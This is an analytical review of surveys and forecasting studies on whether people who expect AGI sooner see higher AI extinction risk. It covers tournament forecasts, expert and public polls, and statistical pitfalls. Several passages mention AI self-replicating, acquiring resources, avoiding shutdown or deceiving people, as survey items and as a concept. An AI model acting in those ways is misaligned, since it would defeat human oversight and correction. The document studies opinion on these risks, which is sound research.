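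*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, but that this more than quadruples if they assume that AGI, or AI that makes the world economy grow by over 15% in a year, arrives by 2070. They give AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance, so those scenarios account for about half of the AI extinction risk they see. Part of the increase comes from the 2100 deadline, because earlier AGI leaves more time for extinction to happen before then. Even a fivefold increase would leave their estimate below 2%, while the AI experts gave 3% without assuming an early date. Most superforecasters would apparently still disagree with the experts about how dangerous AGI is, even if they came to accept that it was near.

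Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term. This suggests that their high risk estimates did not come mostly from expecting rapid progress, which would be expected to make their short-term forecasts stand out too. The researchers explain the pattern as people looking for evidence that confirms what they already think, and doing so more freely when their forecasts won't soon be tested. On that account, a person's fear of a distant AI catastrophe depends less on what she expects from AI in the next few years than on a broader view she already held.

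The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the short-range questions that now have answers. AI progressed faster than either the superforecasters or the AI experts expected, and the superforecasters were further off. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, while AI experts had given them 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and AI experts 8.6%.

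So the less worried group also expected slower progress, and was wrong. But across individuals, the correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. This is only weak evidence against a link between timelines and risk, because the accuracy scores include questions on clean hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress was slower than both groups forecast. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have scored better on the AI questions but worse on the climate ones.

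### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up study to find out what the two sides really disagreed about. They recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

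The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for a million years. Billions of people living under the permanent control of an AI wouldn't count. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

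Different expectations about the next few years accounted for very little of this gap. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the one whose answer would bring the groups closest together was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of people from opposing groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

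Progress in AI abilities mattered even less to some participants. One question was whether an AI-controlled robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions by 2030. One concerned participant would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 17.5% to 21% if this happened. One sceptic thought it 75% likely but would have stayed at 1.1% whether or not it happened, because they expected rapid progress in robotics and did not see it as a reason to fear extinction.

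Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They could still have expected AGI at different times within the century, and other answers suggest that the concerned group expected it sooner. That group gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

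The two groups were furthest apart on what happens after AGI. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven answered "never". The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies and governments would take years to adopt what researchers had built. Rosenberg and colleagues count the time until AI far exceeds humans in every relevant field as one of four main sources of the disagreement about risk. The others are how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

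However, the 405-year gap reflects views about the danger of AI as well as timelines. A sceptic who expects people to keep superhuman AI under control will give a late date for AI taking over the future, or no date at all. Her answer already includes a judgment about the danger, so it can't independently explain her risk estimate.

Better evidence that timing separates the groups comes from a wider question about bad outcomes. It included extinction, but also AI causing the loss of half the world's population or a severe fall in human well-being. Participants spread their probability over three periods:

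| Period | Concerned group (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The groups nearly agree about the risk over a thousand years. A survey with a deadline of 2100 would capture most of the risk the concerned group sees, but only about a quarter of the risk the sceptics see. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Some people who look unworried in surveys of "p(doom)" may therefore think AI is likely to do terrible harm, but in later centuries.

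Participants disagreed about whether faster progress would be bad news. Ten of the 22 said that economic growth above 15% in a year before 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Six of the eight who would lower their estimate were in the concerned group. One of them reasoned that such fast growth would be a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI.

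Six concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the eight weeks of the project, and none raised them. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six said they lowered their estimates because of how people were reacting to AI risk. One moved from 60% to 30%, partly because they thought the change in public mood had made a slowdown in AI research more likely. Another moved from 25% to 20% because people in relevant positions were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

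If GPT-4 also made any of these three expect AGI sooner, their risk estimates fell as their timelines shortened. That would be reasonable, because an impressive AI model can lead people who would otherwise have ignored safety to start working on it.

All of these comparisons come from 22 people whom the researchers chose because they disagreed about risk. That selection left out almost everyone with a middling view, so the study can show which beliefs go with a very high or very low risk estimate, but not how strongly expected AGI dates and risk estimates go together among specialists in general.

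### When AGI should arrive, and when it will

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had a more typical sample of AI researchers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

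Field asked respondents when people should build AGI, not when they expected it, so his results are not evidence about expected timelines. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The possible answers were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Respondents who preferred what Field calls "shorter AGI timelines" tended to think that the risks of AI are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8.

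Field's correlation shows that people who think AI is safe want AGI sooner. It doesn't measure when they expect AGI, so it doesn't contradict the Summit result that shorter timelines go with more concern. Someone who thinks AGI is harmless and useful will want it soon even if she doesn't expect it until 2080, and someone who is terrified of it will never want it, even if he expects it in 2029.

His statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" does mention timing, and 42% of respondents agreed with it. But as the first section explained, it combines a date with a level of worry. Since 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements if the same people rated both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't need AGI, or they may have thought that worrying is a job for specialists.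 Either way, agreement with the AGI statement doesn't reliably identify unconcerned people.

The survey statement closest to a separate measure of beliefs about timing is that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, since people who think a new breakthrough is necessary will usually expect a longer wait. Safety researchers agreed most, with an average of 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry staff. They were also the least likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The Persuasion Tournament shows the same pattern and has the same weakness, because people who become safety researchers are already concerned. This survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

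Across the whole sample, Field found that respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like resources and self-preservation. The correlation is about as strong as the Summit's between date and risk, although the two surveys measured concern differently. Whether a researcher has read the AI safety literature may predict her view of the danger about as well as her expected date for AGI does.

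Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained the alignment problem. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid description of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article on AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

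Ratings moved slightly towards more concern, but the changes weren't statistically significant, and the emotional account of the near future had much the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a simple comparison of two texts would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is very large for a few minutes of reading. Comparing each person's ratings before and after makes the test more sensitive, but the study could still easily have missed a modest effect.

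The texts also differed in author, tone and subject, so the experiment wouldn't have isolated the effect of an earlier date even with thousands of readers. Some readers rejected the forecasts they read. One compared the reasoning to how the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends trends in computer chips until they reach human-level intelligence, and another objected that nobody can predict the future by extending a line on a graph. Field asked how convincing people found the text but not when they now expected AGI, so his results can't show whether anyone who read that AGI was close came to believe it.

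## Surveys of the general public

No published survey of the general public seems to report whether people who expect AGI sooner worry more about catastrophe or think it more likely. In several surveys, researchers asked the same people about both AGI timing and catastrophe, but reported the answers separately.

### Surveys that asked about both

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which uses representative samples of American adults, comes closest to answering this question. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds: one in late 2021 with 1,232 people, a repeat in spring 2023 with 1,169, and a supplement of new questions in mid-2023 with 1,099. Only the supplement included a question about when AGI would arrive. Excluding answers of "never", the median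 estimates were two years until AGI and five until superintelligence.

Of the same respondents, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", a rough estimate of risk, and 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race, a measure of worry. These totals don't show whether Americans who expect AGI sooner are more likely to give these answers. The totals could be the same even if nearly everyone who expected AGI within two years had disagreed that extinction was likely.

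The main text of the paper does not report a correlation between when respondents expect AGI and how much they fear AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data to study how perceived risk and trust relate to support for regulating AI, and none of its three research questions involves AGI dates. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the correlation. With about a thousand answers, a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about ±0.06, compared with roughly ±0.25 for the 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security.

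Between 2021 and 2023, perceived threat rose and expected timelines shortened, as the usual assumption predicts. The share of people who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. Respondents also expected sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, to arrive sooner. However, Anthis and colleagues advise caution about that result because they changed the wording of the timing question between rounds. They have no 2021 figure for AGI. They also surveyed different people each time, so nobody can check whether the people whose timelines changed were the ones who came to feel more threatened. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and could have changed both answers without one affecting the other.

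A newer poll, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), has the same gap. It surveyed 2,000 American adults. The institute has a side in the debate, since it published the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in advanced AI development. Of those surveyed, 49% expected AI as good as skilled human experts within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Two thirds put the chance of "significant harm to humanity" at 61% or more if developers build advanced AI without proper safeguards, but "significant harm" could include outcomes much less severe than a catastrophe.

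Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which contains the full results, breaks them down by respondents' knowledge of current AI, but not by the dates they gave. Among those who scored high on knowledge, 86% thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, and 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Among low scorers, the figures were 59% and 48%. Knowledge could therefore be a third factor that makes people both expect powerful AI and fear it.

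But the score partly measures alarm, because a perfect score required saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who believes this has a reason to be afraid. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

### Worry and belief in superhuman AI

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults how likely it was that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people, and related their answers to worry. This is the closest thing to a test, among the public, of whether people who expect AGI sooner worry more. It isn't a direct test because the question didn't ask when, so someone who expects superhuman AI in 2300 could answer "highly likely".

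Respondents said how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. An estimated 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all. Those who expected AI to do more harm than good worried more, and this was the strongest of the three associations compared. Believing that AI might cause extinction within 50 years came second, and believing in superhuman AI came last. The analysis controlled for age, sex, race, region, education, income, party and the other answers about AI.

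Holding those other answers constant may understate how much belief in superhuman AI contributes to worry. Suppose a man reads that AI will become smarter than people, concludes that it could wipe them out, and starts to worry. His belief about AI's abilities caused his worry, but an analyst who compares him only with people who think extinction equally likely will attribute it to his view of extinction. Relating AGI dates to worry while holding risk estimates constant would create the same problem.

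Older respondents were more doubtful that AI would overtake people and less likely to expect extinction, so pooling all ages would make the two beliefs correlate even if neither affected the other. Pooling men and women would have the opposite effect, because women doubted superhuman AI more than men did but expected more harm from AI.

Rethink Priorities also estimated that 9% of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. So about 13% seem to think the danger is real but mostly more than a decade away. A poll that asked only about the next 10 years would count them as unconcerned.

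The 9% is surprisingly low next to the AIMS results from a few weeks later. The median AIMS respondent expected superintelligence in five years, and nearly half the sample thought AI was likely to cause extinction. If people connected those two beliefs, far more than 9% would probably fear extinction within ten years. The surveys had different samples and wording, and some people may expect a long gap between superintelligence and disaster. But many people may simply answer questions about dates and extinction without connecting the two.

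Risk estimates are also only weakly related to priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and listed AI. This means about a third of the voters who listed AI thought extinction likely, not much more than the 27% among all voters. Rounding makes the third very approximate, but a study that measured concern by priority could easily miss a link between timelines and risk estimates.

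### Who expects AGI in Sweden

People who expect AGI soon and look forward to it would weaken the usual association, and a Swedish survey seems at first to have found many of them. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in 2024 and received 1,026 replies. They asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. They then sorted respondents into three groups using latent class analysis, which looks for people with similar patterns of answers.

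| Share of each group expecting | Optimists (46.7%) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Sceptics (11.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical advances | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| A much better standard of living | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| A very large rise in unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |

The question closest to AI catastrophe was whether AI would lead to superintelligent machines that people can't control. Among the ambivalents, 65% said it would, compared with 11% of the optimists. The ambivalents therefore made up about four fifths of the respondents who expected such machines.

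Only 28.4% of respondents expected AGI, which the question described as computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as people. Fors Connolly and colleagues left this answer out when sorting respondents into groups because they considered AGI neither good nor bad in itself, and they don't report it by group. Their paper therefore can't show whether the optimists expect AGI sooner than the ambivalents do, or how many of them expect it at all.

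The optimists in this survey mostly share a belief in better medicine, not enthusiasm for AGI. Nearly 72% of respondents said AGI would never happen. Sceptics make up only 11% of the sample, so even if all of them said "never", about two thirds of the other two groups combined must have said it too. Among the respondents who did expect AGI, nearly half expected it within ten years and about a fifth in more than twenty.

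The missing dates matter a great deal. Imagine a country with the same three groups, in which everyone expects AGI eventually, the ambivalents put the risk of catastrophe at 40%, and everyone else puts it at 5%. The correlation between date and risk then depends on who expects AGI first:

| Ambivalents expect AGI in | Optimists expect AGI in | Sceptics expect AGI in | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
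| 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | −0.70 |
| 2040 | 2040 | 2100 | −0.30 |
| 2050 | 2030 | 2100 | +0.15 |

In the last row, the most excited people have the shortest timelines, and the correlation changes sign. Risk estimates rise from 5% among people who expect AGI in 2030 to 40% among those who expect it in 2050, then fall back to 5% for later dates. Because r measures only straight-line relations, a researcher who published it alone would report a weak association and miss this rise and fall.

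The Swedish paper reports one correlation between AGI dates and a frightening outcome. Among people who expected both AGI and uncontrollable superintelligence, those who gave an earlier date for AGI tended to give an earlier date for uncontrollable superintelligence (r = 0.70). People who didn't expect uncontrollable superintelligence gave no date for it, so the calculation left them out. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether people who expect AGI soon are more likely to expect disaster.

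People who expected AGI sooner also tended to expect good outcomes sooner, including better living standards (a correlation of 0.57) and medical breakthroughs (0.43). Apparently, some people expect AI to bring major changes quickly, both good and bad, while others pick late dates for any development they are asked about.

### Comparing the public with experts

Comparing the public with experts also seems to give the usual assumption some support. As the first section explained, the Americans whom GovAI surveyed in 2018 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) decades sooner than AI researchers did. They also expected more harm from it than the researchers did. When asked about its long-run effect on humanity, 34% of the Americans thought it would be harmful on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that covered possible human extinction. Just over a quarter thought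 it would be good.

The researchers gave each outcome a probability, averaging 27% for an extremely good one and 9% for an extremely bad one. To compare the groups, GovAI converted both sets of answers to a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good). The public averaged −0.17 and the researchers +0.08, so the public was more pessimistic, but by only a quarter of a point.

Even a large difference would not show that individuals who expect HLMI sooner expect more harm. Inferring a relationship among individuals from a comparison of groups is known as the ecological fallacy. Four invented people are enough to show how it goes wrong:

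| | Expects AGI in | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carla, shop manager | 2030 | 10% |
| Dev, bus driver | 2040 | 20% |
| Erik, AI researcher | 2050 | 2% |
| Fay, AI researcher | 2060 | 12% |

On average, the two members of the public expect AGI in 2035 and put the risk at 15%, while the two researchers expect it in 2055 and put the risk at 7%. As in the real surveys, the group that expects AGI sooner sees more danger. But within each group, the person who expects AGI later is more pessimistic (Dev compared with Carla, and Fay compared with Erik).

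Combining all four in one calculation gives r = −0.21, close to the real correlation among the Summit's attendees. This doesn't help, because the result comes entirely from the difference between the two occupations. Researchers differ from the public in many ways besides their timelines. They know how often AI systems fail, and most of them presumably like their work. Any of these differences could make them less worried, regardless of when they expect AGI.

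Comparing countries has the same weakness. Americans in the AIMS survey expected AGI almost immediately and about half thought extinction likely, while most Swedes expected neither AGI nor uncontrollable superintelligence. This pattern is consistent with the usual assumption that people who expect AGI sooner worry more, but many other differences between the two countries and the two questionnaires could also explain it.

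GovAI asked all 2,000 respondents when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and how good or bad they expected its outcome to be, so it had the data to test whether the two are related. Its report gives a correlation of 0.69 between expected outcome and support for developing HLMI, but doesn't report the correlation between expected outcome and forecast date.

### Dates from people who have rarely thought about AGI

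If someone calculates the missing correlation, it may well be weaker than the real link, because many people who give a date for AGI had none in mind until they saw the question. In a 2024 poll of Americans by the research firm Public First, 44% said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. Rethink Priorities warns that questions on unfamiliar subjects like this may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot.

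A survey might ask a retired plumber how many years it will be until the first AGI. He isn't sure what the letters stand for, and he has used a chatbot only twice, once to identify a weed and once to write a birthday poem. He answers "2" because he liked the poem. If the chatbot had just given him the wrong train time, he might have answered "20". His answer reflects a real impression of AI, but it isn't a forecast he would plan around, and it probably wouldn't worry him.

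The AIMS answers about sentient AI suggest how common this is. When Anthis and colleagues asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 23.8% said it never could and another 38.0% weren't sure. When they asked the same sample how many years it would take and offered no "not sure" option, only 10.0% chose "never". At least one person in eight must therefore have ruled out sentient AI in one answer and, in another, given a date for it or said it already exists. Many of those who weren't sure must also have given one of those answers.

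Dates for AGI look just as unreliable. The AIMS supplement did not define AGI, and its respondents expected it three years before "human-level AI", although many people use the two terms to mean much the same thing. In a 2023 Public First poll, 56% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. Someone who thought 2035 most likely would be part of that majority, but their date would be far later than the 2023 AIMS median for human-level AI.

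A few extreme answers can distort a correlation even more. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which is about AI that has its own experiences rather than AGI, includes 377 date predictions from the public with a median of 2050. The middle half lie between 2030 and 2070, but the standard deviation is 433 years. A single answer of the year 10,000 would produce most of that. An ordinary correlation would then depend heavily on how worried that one person was. Analysts can avoid this by correlating ranks, which ignore how far the latest date is from the others.

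Ranking doesn't remove ordinary guesswork, which shrinks a correlation in a predictable way. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences between them, as opposed to chance. If the errors in the two answers are unrelated, then

observed r ≈ true r × √(reliability of dates × reliability of worry).

If the true correlation is −0.40, and the measures of worry and AGI dates have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the survey will show a correlation of about −0.18. An analyst could estimate the reliabilities by asking the same people again a few weeks later, then use them to correct the observed correlation. AIMS data can't provide these estimates because its researchers exclude anyone who took part in an earlier round.

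People may also overlook a time period stated in the question. In an experiment described in GovAI's *Appendix C*, researchers asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and randomly varied whether the question referred to 10, 20 or 50 years ahead or gave no period. The answers barely differed. In contrast, the adults in the 2023 extinction poll answered for both 10 and 50 years, and more than twice as many saw a moderate chance of extinction over the longer period. The two surveys asked about different outcomes, and people may expect about the same balance of jobs in 10 years as in 50. But people also seem likely to pay more attention to a time period when they can compare it with another.

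Careless answering can create a correlation as well as weaken one. If a questionnaire lists "less than 1 year" and "very concerned" first, someone who ticks the first option on every question will report a very early AGI date and extreme worry. A few hundred such respondents could produce a correlation where none exists. GovAI found signs of inattention in its own survey. Some respondents didn't tick industrial robots when asked which technologies use robotics, and people who finished the questionnaire unusually quickly or slowly were more likely to miss such obvious answers. Reversing the order of the options for a random half of the sample would show how much of a correlation comes from careless ticking.

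## Risk estimates as forecast dates moved closer

Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers as a group brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 13 years. If expecting AGI sooner makes people more concerned, the researchers' risk estimates should have risen at about the same time. Traits such as temperament hardly change across a whole profession in one year, so they can't explain much of a sudden shift in those estimates.

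### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts used almost the same survey questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the risk question with the longest record, respondents assume HLMI will exist and estimate the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
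| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | – |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* first gave the 2022 forecast date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues revised it to 2060 after making small changes to their code and data cleaning. The 2024 forecast date comes from Portfolio. The last column has a gap because news coverage of the 2024 round focused on a different risk question.

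The forecast date barely moved from 2016 to 2022, but the wait until that date shrank by seven years, mostly because time had passed. Someone who worries about how little time is left therefore had reason to worry more. The wait shrank by another 14 years in the next round, but the median risk estimate was still 5%.

If every respondent had followed McAleese's guess that each year of preparation removes one percentage point of risk, moving the forecast date 13 years closer would have raised the median risk estimate from 5% to about 18%. At half a point per year, the median would have reached 11.5%, which many people would have rounded to 10%. Rounding could therefore hide a small effect of nearer dates on risk estimates, but not a large one, unless something else pushed the estimates down.

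The median risk estimate may have stayed the same because two effects offset each other. Researchers could have become more afraid because AGI seemed closer, and less afraid because governments had noticed the danger. The 2023 round followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but also two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and the first moves towards regulation in several countries. Some of the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study lowered their estimates that spring because people were taking the danger more seriously.

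The shift in dates seems to be real. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect of this on opinion. The question's wording doesn't explain the shift either. Even respondents who got the wording that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years ahead in 2023, compared with 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

Yet the same researchers hardly changed their forecasts for particular tasks. The dates for 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. But some researchers may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of what it could do next year, and such a change might not affect how dangerous they think it is.

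### Why the median doubled in 2024

The latest risk figures come from the broader question, which counts permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the December 2024 round.

So the median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. This can happen because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and the other 49 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If two people then move from 5% to 10%, the median rises to 10%, but the mean rises by only a tenth of a point. The real answers were split about this evenly, with 51% of respondents across the three versions of the question in 2024 giving at least a 10% chance.

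The rise in the mean is small enough that it could be due to chance. A total of 1,489 people answered one of the three versions. If a third of them got the general version, and their estimates varied as much as the Summit attendees' did, the difference between the two yearly means would have a margin of error of about ±2.5 points. Even if the whole rise were real and due entirely to the five-year shift in the date, it would amount to 0.4 points of risk for each year the date moved.

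The choice of question affected the estimates more than the passing of a year did. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a mean of 9% for the "extremely bad" question, about seven points below the same survey's mean for extinction or disempowerment. Using the first measure for 2023 and the second for 2024 would make it seem that fear of AI had doubled.

Support for AI safety research didn't consistently rise as forecast dates moved closer either. AI Impacts noted that about a third of respondents in both 2022 and 2023 wanted society to prioritise it "much more", more than twice the share in 2016. Support therefore rose between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date barely changed, and levelled off in 2023, when the date moved much closer. But the question asks about a change from the current priority, so respondents who thought safety research had gained a lot of attention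 in 2023 could have become more concerned and still given the same answer.

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited authors at 19,874 email addresses to take part in the latest round, and about 10% replied. The survey's researchers think employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals from which the survey draws its names. If these employees expect AGI sooner than academics do, the forecast for the whole field may have moved more than the table shows.

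None of these yearly totals shows whether the individuals who expect HLMI sooner see more risk, but individual survey answers can. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to its 2022 survey, and the 2023 survey was much larger, with 1,714 people giving dates for HLMI and 2,704 rating its outcome. If most of those who gave dates also rated the outcome, a correlation near zero between the two answers would have a margin of error of about ±0.05. An analyst should calculate the correlation separately for each wording of the date question. People who studied in Asia should also be analysed separately from everyone else, because in 2023 they expected HLMI 11 years earlier.

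### Asking the same people again

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that a stable average can hide a lot of individual change. The researchers wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and could compare the dates that 49 of them gave in the two surveys. Over those three years, this group's combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. A new sample of conference authors gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that the researchers calculated for the original 2016 sample.

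With only 49 people, the 14-year shift could be chance. We can't tell from the main results, which combine the risk answers of old and new respondents, whether those who pushed their dates back also lowered their risk estimates. The combined median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016 and 2022. Most of the respondents answered about a slightly looser definition of HLMI, which may explain part of the dip. Still, if the median can fall to 2% and return to 5% while the forecast date hardly moves, a rise from 5% to 10% isn't strong evidence that people are responding to dates.

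The dates also depend a little on how they are calculated. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must choose which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. *Forecasting AI Progress* combined them differently from the original team, so it gives 2058 for the 2016 survey instead of 2061. That three-year difference is small compared with the 13-year shift in 2023, but it is more than half the size of the five-year shift that followed.

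The Forecasting Research Institute now has a much better instrument, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to use to survey the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly for three years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth survey, from April and May 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. AGI here means AI that can outperform a professional in the top 10% in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

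The panel answered questions about catastrophe a few weeks later, in the ninth wave. The institute's published highlights report the two sets of answers separately, so they don't show whether panellists who forecast earlier dates also gave higher risk estimates. The highlights also include no earlier answers to either question for comparison.

Panellists answered one question twice, in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They predicted how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Those are small changes, but 15% of participants moved up by more than a full level and 11% moved down by more than one, and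 most of this movement cancelled out in the averages.

The scale measures importance, whether good or bad, so a rise doesn't mean that anyone became more afraid. But the same two waves allow a comparison of the three groups on progress, harm and overall outlook:

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours (median year) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
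| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (median chance) | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The groups that expect faster progress also think a serious accident or attack is more likely, but they are more optimistic about AI overall. The table therefore supports describing people who expect rapid progress as either more worried or less worried, depending on the measure. The harm in the second row is also far smaller than extinction. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts had earlier dates for advanced AI and higher estimates of extinction risk. In 2026 the superforecasters have the slightly earlier date for AGI, but this does not show that they have also become the more worried group.

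### Which belief moves first

An analyst with two waves of answers from the same people can calculate how much each person's expected AGI year and risk estimate changed, then correlate the changes. This removes the influence of fixed traits, but if dates and risk estimates moved together, the analyst still wouldn't know which moved first.

To find out, she could use what statisticians call a cross-lagged model, which predicts each belief at the second wave from both beliefs at the first:

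worry₂ = a × worry₁ + b × date₁ + error

date₂ = c × date₁ + d × worry₁ + error

If b is negative, people who began with an earlier date became more worried than others who had started out equally worried. For example, suppose two panellists both rate their worry at 5 out of 10 in January, but one expects AGI in 2032 and the other in 2052. If b is −0.05, the first will on average be one point more worried than the second by July. If d is negative, people who began more worried went on to give earlier dates than others who had started with the same date. If two panellists both answer 2040 in January but rate their worry at 8 and 3, and d is −1, the more worried one's date in July will on average be five years earlier than the other's. Both b and d could be negative, and then each belief would reinforce the other.

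This method can make an earlier AGI date look like the cause of worry that was already there. Worry ratings are rough, so if two people both choose 5, the one who expects AGI in 2032 may already be slightly more worried. If her rating rises by July to reflect that difference, the date will seem to have caused the increase. A person's general gloominess can also keep pushing both answers in the same direction. With three or more survey waves, an analyst can remove most of that influence by comparing each person with their own average. But if worry rises within a day of reading that AGI is near and fades within a month, surveys six months apart will miss it.

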